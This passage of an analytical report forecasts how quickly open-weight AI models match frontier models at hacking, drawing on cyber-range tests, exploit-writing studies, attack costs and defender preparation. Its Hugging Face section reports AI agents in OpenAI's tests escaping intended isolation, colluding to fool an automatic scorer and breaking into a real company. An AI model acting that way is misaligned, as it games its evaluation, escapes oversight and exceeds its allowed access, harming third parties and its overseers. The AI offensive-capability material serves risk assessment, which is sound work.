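Constantin reports that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, got the 85.7% score. If Moonshot measured it correctly, anyone who wanted the ability that Moonshot had removed could download DeepSeek's model instead. One company's filtering delays the spread of hacking ability only if the other open-weight developers filter too.

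Moonshot says it aims only to keep an open release from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In effect, the company is promising a minimum lag of three months, which would be shorter than nearly every lag in the table above. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders can't verify it.

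### What an open-weight attack costs

Open-weight models are cheaper to run as well as easier to obtain, but the savings vary by model. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' list prices, the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help little if the model cannot get past a particular step, and its average progress does not suggest that it could finish. The open-weight models did save money on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

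Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on the new ranges cost about $42, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The $42 excludes failed runs. If those cost about the same, the average cost per success is $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten runs succeeded, and $420 on the harder version, where one in ten did. Failed runs may cost more, since a model that never reaches the goal can keep going until it uses up its budget of 200 million tokens.

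Refusals added almost nothing to these costs. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only a few, so refusals also did little to distort their scores as a measure of ability.

### Models for an ordinary computer

The lags above are all for models too large to fit on one ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, which makes it faster, but the computer still has to hold them all in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about the same size. Published figures for GLM-5.3 range from 320 billion to 700 billion parameters. Even 320 billion would take up 160 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, five times the memory of the gaming card in Epoch AI's study.

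A few tests include small models. *Pentest Tests* (2026) covers a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series and Google's Gemma 4 31B, both run locally. Each of its tests gives a model 15 minutes to exploit one specific misconfiguration in a server cluster. In AISLE's experiments, small models recognised known vulnerabilities in selected pieces of code. Both sets of tests are too narrow to show when a small model will write a browser exploit or complete a 32-step attack.

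The figure of 12 to 18 months is therefore untested for hacking by models that run on ordinary computers. It might be too long, since small models have matched frontier models on general benchmarks in six to 12 months. It might also be far too short for the hardest skills, since DeepSeek's smallest distilled model lost much more of the original's ability on hard problems than on easy ones. Large open-weight models have also lagged frontier models more on long attacks than on short tasks, and small models may lag even more on long attacks.

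The abilities that appeared with Mythos Preview will not be 12 months old until April 2027. Evaluators could test the 12-month figure sooner on older abilities. For example, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 published vulnerabilities in April 2024, and evaluators could give the same 15 to today's small models.

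## Does success in a test mean success against real targets?

In tests, open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. But a criminal who downloads an open-weight model has to use it on real networks, where a security team may notice the intrusion and stop it.

### What cyber ranges leave out

Even after Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. In July, AISI reported that its ranges still lacked all three.

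Newer ranges have closed some of these gaps. Doing Life has antivirus software. Zero Energy has stronger controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route, but it still has no security team. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

The lack of defenders matters all the more because Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection.

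Defenders would also make speed more important. Suppose that in each hour a security team has a chance *d* of spotting the intruder and removing it. An attack that takes *t* hours then runs to the end with probability

(1 − *d*)^*t*

The table applies this formula to the times the Astra models needed on Zero Energy.

| Chance of removal per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra, median (42.6 hours) |
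|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in the test) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

The two models look equally successful on an unwatched network. Against a team with a 5% chance per hour of detecting an attack, the faster model would get through about four times as often. A team with a 20% chance would stop nearly all attacks by either model. This assumes that both models are equally likely to be detected in any given hour, but a faster model might set off more alarms, and a model that detected the monitoring might slow down.

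KBY Technologies quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as warning against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those without the basic protections that official schemes require. It expected such attacks to be detectable, though defenders would still need to respond in time.

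A little evidence also comes from outside the ranges. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. The models can evidently find weaknesses that nobody planted, but in this case the owner's staff were using them rather than defending against them.

### RAND's trial with human participants

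Ranges test a model working alone, but many attackers are people who use AI for help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that measured this help. AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to study attackers below expert level.

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

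The challenges included three complete attacks. AI's effects on completion rates were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

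A result like this doesn't rule out a useful effect, because the groups were small. Suppose that 8 of 40 novices finished an attack without AI and 15 of 40 finished it with AI. The difference is 17.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 37 points, so AI might have made no difference or nearly tripled the number of novices who finished.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue but didn't make them better at every later step. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times.

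The trial may be a poor guide to what attackers can do in late 2026. The newest model tested, GPT-5, came out 13 months before GPT-6 Astra. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would have grown almost sevenfold in that time.

People also use the models differently now. A novice in the trial had to carry out the attack with AI help, but a model like Mythos Preview can carry out most or all of a simulated attack alone, so the user's skill matters much less. Refusals are probably less of an obstacle with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but more of one with Astra.

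### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July 2026 was an attack on a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account of it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents (copies of the models working with tools) had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts.

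OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had impossible tasks, and they began working together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day as many of the agents' runs ended. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

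Unlike a range, Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences, and the agents still got in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that the agents did in hours work that would take a skilled human weeks. It also says that Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. The attack is therefore evidence that models can break into a real network, but not that they can stay there unnoticed.

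OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the agents were mostly not running on a cheap or public model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, put GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

That doesn't prove that the attack needed such a model. A share of the activity is not a success rate, and the investigation did not compare the model with a cheaper one in the same position. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the speed and autonomy were new, but the techniques were not. OpenAI called the prototype a "highly-persistent internal model", and a weaker model might have been capable of the same techniques but stopped sooner.

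Few attackers could match the scale of the incident. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model credits just to investigate it. The investigation relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and it was not meant to assess the extent of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Attacks by criminals and states

By autumn, governments and companies were reporting deliberate attacks as well. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) described Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from simple prompting to autonomous frameworks, in which several AI agents work together. The tracker covers misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. Google sells both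 cheap and top-end versions of Gemini, so knowing that attackers used Gemini is not enough to tell whether they needed a frontier model.

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used harnesses that security professionals had built for authorised testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combined these with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell unauthorised access to models through their developers' services. They could supply a closed frontier model as easily as a cheap one, so some attackers may have used frontier models. But those who used cheap open models evidently did not need a frontier model.

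*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity. Martin notes that one of the harnesses was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

None of the weaknesses were new, however, and the NCSC thought that following best practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Cheap models can succeed because real attackers choose their targets. A model that can break into only one network in 100 will probably score zero in ten runs on a range, but an attacker who tries it on 1,000 organisations can expect about ten break-ins. A capability threshold measured on a hardened range is therefore a poor guide to when attacks on careless organisations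 will begin.

The NCSC also found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that this could change. They may be less noisy than it found, because people can't report attacks they don't notice.

### From patch to exploit in hours

Attackers often use one-day vulnerabilities, also called N-days, because many users take time to install a fix. Attackers can learn roughly where the flaw was from the published fix, and may write an exploit before users install it.

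Attackers used to take weeks to exploit a vulnerability after a fix was released. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed vulnerability took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) collected these figures and then measured how quickly Anthropic's models could exploit such vulnerabilities.

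The researchers gave six models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models ran with their safeguards switched off and without internet access. Each model had three attempts per vulnerability at causing a crash, then three more at turning each crash into an exploit that ran unauthorised code.

Mythos Preview caused the intended crash for 14 of the 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 caused the crash for 11 but wrote only two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one exploit each, and the other two models wrote none. As on ExploitBench, the models differed more in writing exploits than in triggering the vulnerabilities. The times are for the fastest of three attempts, so an attacker would have to run several attempts at once to match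 them.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 21 vulnerabilities in the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview took full control of the machine using eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. No other model succeeded, though Opus 4.8 came close. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Microsoft's ratings reflect what human researchers can do, so a company that uses them to decide which updates can wait may delay updates it needs soon.

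A user is exposed for the time it takes to install the update minus the time it takes to write the exploit. The table shows this exposure in days.

| Update installed after | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 days | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 30 days | 0 | 16 | 29.5 |
| 60 days | 30 | 46 | 59.5 |

Windows' automatic update service for businesses forces a restart on day 11. A company that relied on it used to finish updating before most exploits were ready, but could now be exposed for ten days. A company that waits 60 days to update was already exposed for a month or more, so fast exploits make less difference to it.

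Firefox users can be exposed even if they install every update immediately, because the fixes in the study appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now asks organisations to install fixes on internet-connected systems within hours. Hospitals and factories may be unable to do that, because medical devices and industrial equipment often have fixed maintenance windows.

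The comparison with "weeks" may exaggerate the change for the best attackers. The NCSC had already warned in a 2025 assessment that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, as DIGIT reported, so for these attackers the change may be from days to hours. The change is larger for people who could not have written such an exploit at all.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's JavaScript component by itself, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its best results came from one that Anthropic had restricted. But that restriction may have delayed attackers by only a few months, given how well the open-weight GLM-5.3 wrote exploits in August.

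### Does real damage lag behind test scores?

This evidence may mean that damage lags well behind test scores, because attacks need more than technical skill. Attackers also need a motive, a target, a way to profit and a way to avoid arrest. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. By 3 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the discovery of vulnerabilities had surged, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Defenders may have been fixing flaws before attackers could use them.

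The evidence could also mean that the lag is shrinking. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks after warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents.

The NCSC's two November statements can both be true. If 100 groups attack companies each month and the number using AI rises from 5 to 30, AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold while the total stays the same. The count of AI-assisted attacks alone therefore doesn't measure how much extra damage AI has caused.

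The lag probably depends on the target. It has almost disappeared for organisations with old, unrepaired weaknesses, since attackers are already breaking into them with cheap models. There is still little evidence that even the best models can get into a well-maintained network with an alert security team and stay there. Companies between these extremes, which install updates reliably but take a week or two, have the most to lose from exploits that take only hours to develop.

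## How should the spread of hacking ability be forecast?

Forecasting cyber risk from AI requires estimating when a frontier model will reach a given level of ability, how long a model without enforceable safeguards will take to reach the same level, how many attackers will be able to afford to run that model, and how much harm they will do with it. Published tests help a good deal with the first two estimates and very little with the last, so a single date for "AI-powered hacking" combines good evidence with guesswork.

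The model without enforceable safeguards will usually be open-weight, so the open-weight lag gives the date by which almost anyone with suitable hardware could have the hacking ability. Some attackers will get it sooner, by buying illegal access to a closed model or stealing its weights.

### When will an open-weight model match Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The table adds three possible lags to those dates.

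| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Match for GPT-6 Astra | Match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | AISI's estimate for hacking, July 2026 | January to April 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months | AISI's measurements for most of 2025 | March to July 2027 | May to September 2027 |
| 12 to 18 months | The commonly quoted figure | September 2027 to March 2028 | November 2027 to May 2028 |

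Martin reports that the NCSC thinks open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. That forecast fits all the dates in the first two rows and some in the third, so it doesn't help choose between the lags. If the NCSC used "likely" as British intelligence assessments usually do, it meant a 55% to 75% chance.

The shortest lag has the best support because it comes from recent hacking tests and is consistent with Kimi K3.1 Pro's results. But Zero Energy is a long attack on a well-protected network, and in July open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. A match on Zero Energy therefore seems more plausible in spring or early summer 2027 than in January.

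A forecaster can update these estimates as months pass without a match. Suppose someone gives the three lags probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and treats every date within a range as equally likely. If no open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra by early April 2027, the 4-to-7-month range is ruled out and a quarter of the 6-to-10-month range has passed. The remaining probabilities are 22.5% and 10%, which rescale to 69% for the 6-to-10-month lag and 31% for the 12-to-18-month lag. If there is no match by early July, only the 12-to-18-month lag remains possible.

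Test results take time to appear, so a month with no reported advances may still have had some. AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on 8 December, more than six weeks after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Anyone updating a forecast should allow for a similar delay.

### Why release dates understate the lag

Developers have a model's hacking abilities before they release the model. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it slowed the release to add safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Counting from that announcement instead of the release adds almost four weeks to any lag. The true starting point was even earlier, because Astra already had the abilities when OpenAI made the announcement.

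Open-weight developers also hold models back, though often for less time. The lag between two developers gaining an ability is

ability lag = release lag + time the closed model was held − time the open-weight model was held

If an open-weight model comes out 4.5 months after a closed one, and its developer held it for half a month before release while the closed model's developer held theirs for two months, the open-weight developer was six months behind.

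A forecaster who wants only a calendar date can ignore how long developers hold models before release, as long as the measured lag and the forecast both start from release. But changes in holding times can distort the forecast. If closed developers spend an extra two months on safety work before each release, the release lag shrinks by two months even though open-weight developers are no faster. Such delays may account for some of any future narrowing.

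### From a downloadable model to harm

The price of a run will probably stop few attackers. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429. If an open-weight model cost as much per run and succeeded once in ten runs, each success would cost about $4,300, which a small criminal group could afford. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because the strongest open-weight models need a data centre, and attackers who rent one must find a hosting company that either doesn't notice the hacking or tolerates it.

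A model that ran on a home computer would remove that obstacle, but such models are still far behind. Booz Allen's September ranking included one, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-35B, which came 17th out of 18. It got into the test network but no further, and it scored zero on finding vulnerabilities. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives a rough rule that abilities that first need a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The rule, which nobody has tested on hacking, would put Astra's abilities on such a chip in about September 2028.

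Harm is the hardest part to forecast, because it depends on several uncertain numbers at once:

harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × success rate × average loss per success

Suppose a forecaster knows each of the four numbers only to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, in either direction. A central estimate of $1 billion would then have a range of about $110 million to $9 billion. If the errors tend to go the same way, the range is wider.

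So far there is no sign that harm jumps when a model passes a test. AI-assisted attacks were already doing serious damage before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026, compromising hundreds of servers and taking hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. In May, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, Google described criminals preparing to attack many organisations with a zero-day exploit that it was highly confident AI had helped to develop.

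Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed to GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos Preview on many tests and was generally released without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair argument against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker when applied to open-weight models, because most attackers could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI's filters.

Countries collect poor statistics on cyberattacks, so even after the fact, people may not know how much harm AI has added. Forecasts of that harm can't be scored properly until better statistics exist. IAPS recommends that the United States set up a bureau of cyber statistics and use mandatory incident reports to track AI's effect.

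### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts of ability are easier to check. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: length of hacking tasks doubles every 8 months, later revised to 4.7 | November 2025, February 2026 | No end date | Both too slow for spring 2026; open since then |
| IAPS: Chinese models could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November "or sooner" | Spring 2026 | September and November 2026 | Correct, but both came early on most tests |
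| Anthropic: Mythos-level models widely available in 6 to 12 months | May 2026 | November 2026 to May 2027 | Early for exploit writing, about on time for network attacks, open for finding vulnerabilities |
| Booz Allen: most models able to complete a whole intrusion within 6 months | September 2026 | March 2027 | Open |
| AISI: Zero Energy would hold for much longer | Before testing Astra | No date | Wrong |
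| NCSC: possible unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months" | November 2026 | No date | Open |
| NCSC: AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | November 2028 | Open |

Cheng and colleagues made Anthropic's forecast on 22 May, so its window opened six months later, on 22 November. By then Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had been writing complete exploits for three months, and Anthropic had rated it almost as good as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out around the start of the window, matched Mythos 5 on attacks against simulated networks. No comparable public test shows whether open-weight models have caught up at finding unknown vulnerabilities in large programs. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro count as "widely available", since both need expensive hardware.

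IAPS forecast when Chinese models would catch up with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in hacking by adding seven months to each model's release date. Seven months is an estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones in general ability, and it was too long for these skills. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks in June, three months before the forecast date, and GLM-5.3's exploit writing was also about three months early. Because the forecast included the words "or sooner", an early arrival could not have proved it wrong.

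Booz Allen's forecast remains unresolved, partly because it is unclear what would count as fulfilling it. A released model doesn't gain ability by itself, so the 18 models in the ranking can't reach Mythos's level unless someone trains them further or gives them better harnesses. Booz Allen may have meant their successors. By 28 October, only three of the 30 models in its index had reached that level, but the index still includes old models, which lower the share. The Next Web points out that the September ranking also left out Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in the same week.

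Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Astra defeated it the first time, perhaps helped by the set-up error. AISI hadn't published how long it expected the range to last, so nobody can say how far off its forecast was.

In contrast, Anthropic expected one trend to level off eventually. The amount its models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts had been doubling every 1.1 months. In May, Cheng and colleagues found that the doubling time for newer models had fallen to 0.7 months. That pace can't last, because it would turn Mythos Preview's $35 million into about $5 trillion within a year. Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in the test, so the trend may level off because the money in the test is limited, whether or not the models have stopped improving.

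The NCSC's 2025 forecast, which runs to 2027, has been fairly accurate. It predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions mainly by improving existing methods, and that most criminal groups would rely on commercial and open-source models. The attacks the NCSC reported in November 2026 used cheap open models against familiar weaknesses. The forecast also said that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in the near term. That prediction is harder to judge, but open-weight models that can write complete exploits make it less certain.

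Most of the settled forecasts were too slow, but this record is biased. A forecast that something will happen by March can be proved right the December before, but it can't be proved wrong until March. Forecasts of events that arrive early are therefore settled first, and a count made before the deadlines will overstate how often forecasts are too slow. The count will be fairer by mid-2027, when Anthropic's and Booz Allen's deadlines have passed.

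### How to make better forecasts

Low pass rates are a poor basis for extrapolation. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds at some attack 2% of the time in March and 8% in June. Extending the pass rate in a straight line, at two percentage points a month, gives 50% after another 21 months. On the log-odds scale, the model gained 252 points in three months and needs 424 more to reach 50%, which would take about five months at the same pace.

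However, a 2% success rate is difficult to measure. Fifty attempts would produce one success on average, and evaluators rarely make more than a dozen attempts at a long attack. They can instead measure partial progress, such as the number of steps completed. In July, Kimi K3's partial credit on ExploitBench showed that open-weight models had already made some of the progress needed for complete exploits. Nobody could have predicted from that score that GLM-5.3 would make most of the remaining progress in a month, because one missing skill can hold a model back and further training can supply it.

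Each skill also needs its own forecast. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, it wrote no complete exploits but finished a 32-step network attack once, so a single date for "reaching the frontier" would not have described both skills. Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, so an open-weight model that matches Astra will not necessarily be stealthier than the models attackers already have.

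A score of zero should change a forecast only slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 failures on Zero Energy make it very unlikely that the model is as reliable as Astra, but they don't rule out that an attacker with a few thousand dollars could succeed with it.

The forecast should also state the number of successes required, the token budget and the harness, because changing either of the last two can change a result by as much as several months of progress. A checkable forecast might read: "By 31 July 2027, AISI will report that an open-weight model has taken over the current version of Zero Energy in at least half of 12 or more runs, using the same harness and token budget as for Astra." It specifies the version because AISI plans to change the range.

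The forecast should include a probability, which none of those in the table did. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. One score means little, but scores on twenty forecasts about separate skills would show whether a forecaster does better than always saying 50%.

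### What the delay is worth

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between frontier models gaining a dangerous ability and everyone else getting it. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The idea has a precedent in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which urged more work on adapting to AI's effects alongside controlling what AI systems can do.

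Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed preventing the spread of dangerous models by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and adding safeguards. Toner objects that this confuses monitoring the most advanced models with keeping a particular ability away from criminals. Governments can do the first by concentrating on the few companies able to pay for the largest training runs, but the second requires watching more and more people because the cost of reproducing the ability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, inspectors would eventually have to examine anyone with enough soil. Toner expects permanent restrictions on AI to become similarly invasive and still fail.

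Delay can still be useful. In Toner's account, the buffer runs from the first clear forecast of an ability until the ability is widely available. Better forecasts or limited measures that slow the spread can therefore lengthen it. OpenAI's warning on 7 August started the buffer for Astra nearly a month before release. If open-weight models follow 4 to 7 months after release, defenders who acted on the warning would have about 5 to 8 months to prepare.

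How much they can do in that time depends on how fast they install fixes. Suppose software makers use a new frontier model to find a set of flaws and publish the fixes two months after the model's release. Suppose too that each organisation updates on a fixed schedule, with update dates spread evenly. The table shows what share of organisations will have the fixes when an open-weight model catches up.

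| Organisation updates | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months | Lag of 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 3 months | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every year | 17% | 42% | 67% | 100% |

In this example, the length of the lag hardly matters for organisations that update monthly, but it determines whether most of those that update once a year are protected. Many of the organisations that update slowly run power grids, water treatment and factories. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that IAPS cites, only 15% updated their industrial systems monthly or more often, and in most sectors updates were quarterly or less often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share feared downtime. Some old equipment will never get a fix because its maker no longer supports it.

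The example favours defenders by assuming they find every important flaw in the first two months. It also leaves out the danger of publishing fixes. Attackers can now turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, so a burst of fixes gives them new ways to attack organisations that update slowly. IAPS warns that faster discovery could increase overall risk if repairs can't keep up.

Buffers also overlap. If frontier models reach a new level every three months and open-weight models are six months behind, defenders are always preparing for two new levels at once. Toner accepts that very fast progress could defeat the strategy, especially if several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

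Some preparation doesn't depend on fixes. Toner suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will face and planning how to recover from them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, and then to deploy AI that watches for attacks continuously. Booz Allen reported that coordinated measures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but it sells such a product and nobody else has checked the figure.

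### Head-start access for defenders

AI developers can make the buffer more useful by giving defenders a new model before attackers can use a similar one. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of mostly large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations, and it donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

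About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised advantage was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model with filters against misuse. Anthropic's head start over the first open-weight model of similar ability lasted four to five months for exploit writing and about seven months for network attacks.

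Defenders used at least some of that time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer. Attacks had not risen to match by late September, which could mean that the head start was working or that attackers were slow to adopt the new models.

The main objection to restricted access is that it leaves many defenders out. IAPS found that Glasswing seemed to exclude the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't afford a model that costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos, which shut out defenders in allied countries. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent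 some legitimate security work.

These exclusions matter less where one company's fix protects everyone. If Google repairs Chrome, a hospital with no access to Mythos benefits as soon as its browsers update. The exclusions matter most for software that no participant maintains, and for mistakes in an organisation's own network setup, which no outside company can repair. The open-weight models in the NCSC's November report were exploiting weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years, and giving large software makers more access would do little to fix them.

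Wider access would help the excluded defenders but would also bring in more people who might leak or misuse the model. Developers are trying to reduce that risk by checking who their customers are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to let approved security workers continue their work while the company blocks suspicious requests more aggressively. IAPS proposes a separate version of Glasswing for industrial systems, run with national laboratories and equipment makers. It also proposes public money for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software.

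Access alone won't put defenders level with attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. An attacker loses only one target if an AI agent crashes it, but a hospital whose own agent shuts down the wrong system may have to cancel operations. The hospital will therefore want people to check what the agent does, which uses up part of the buffer.
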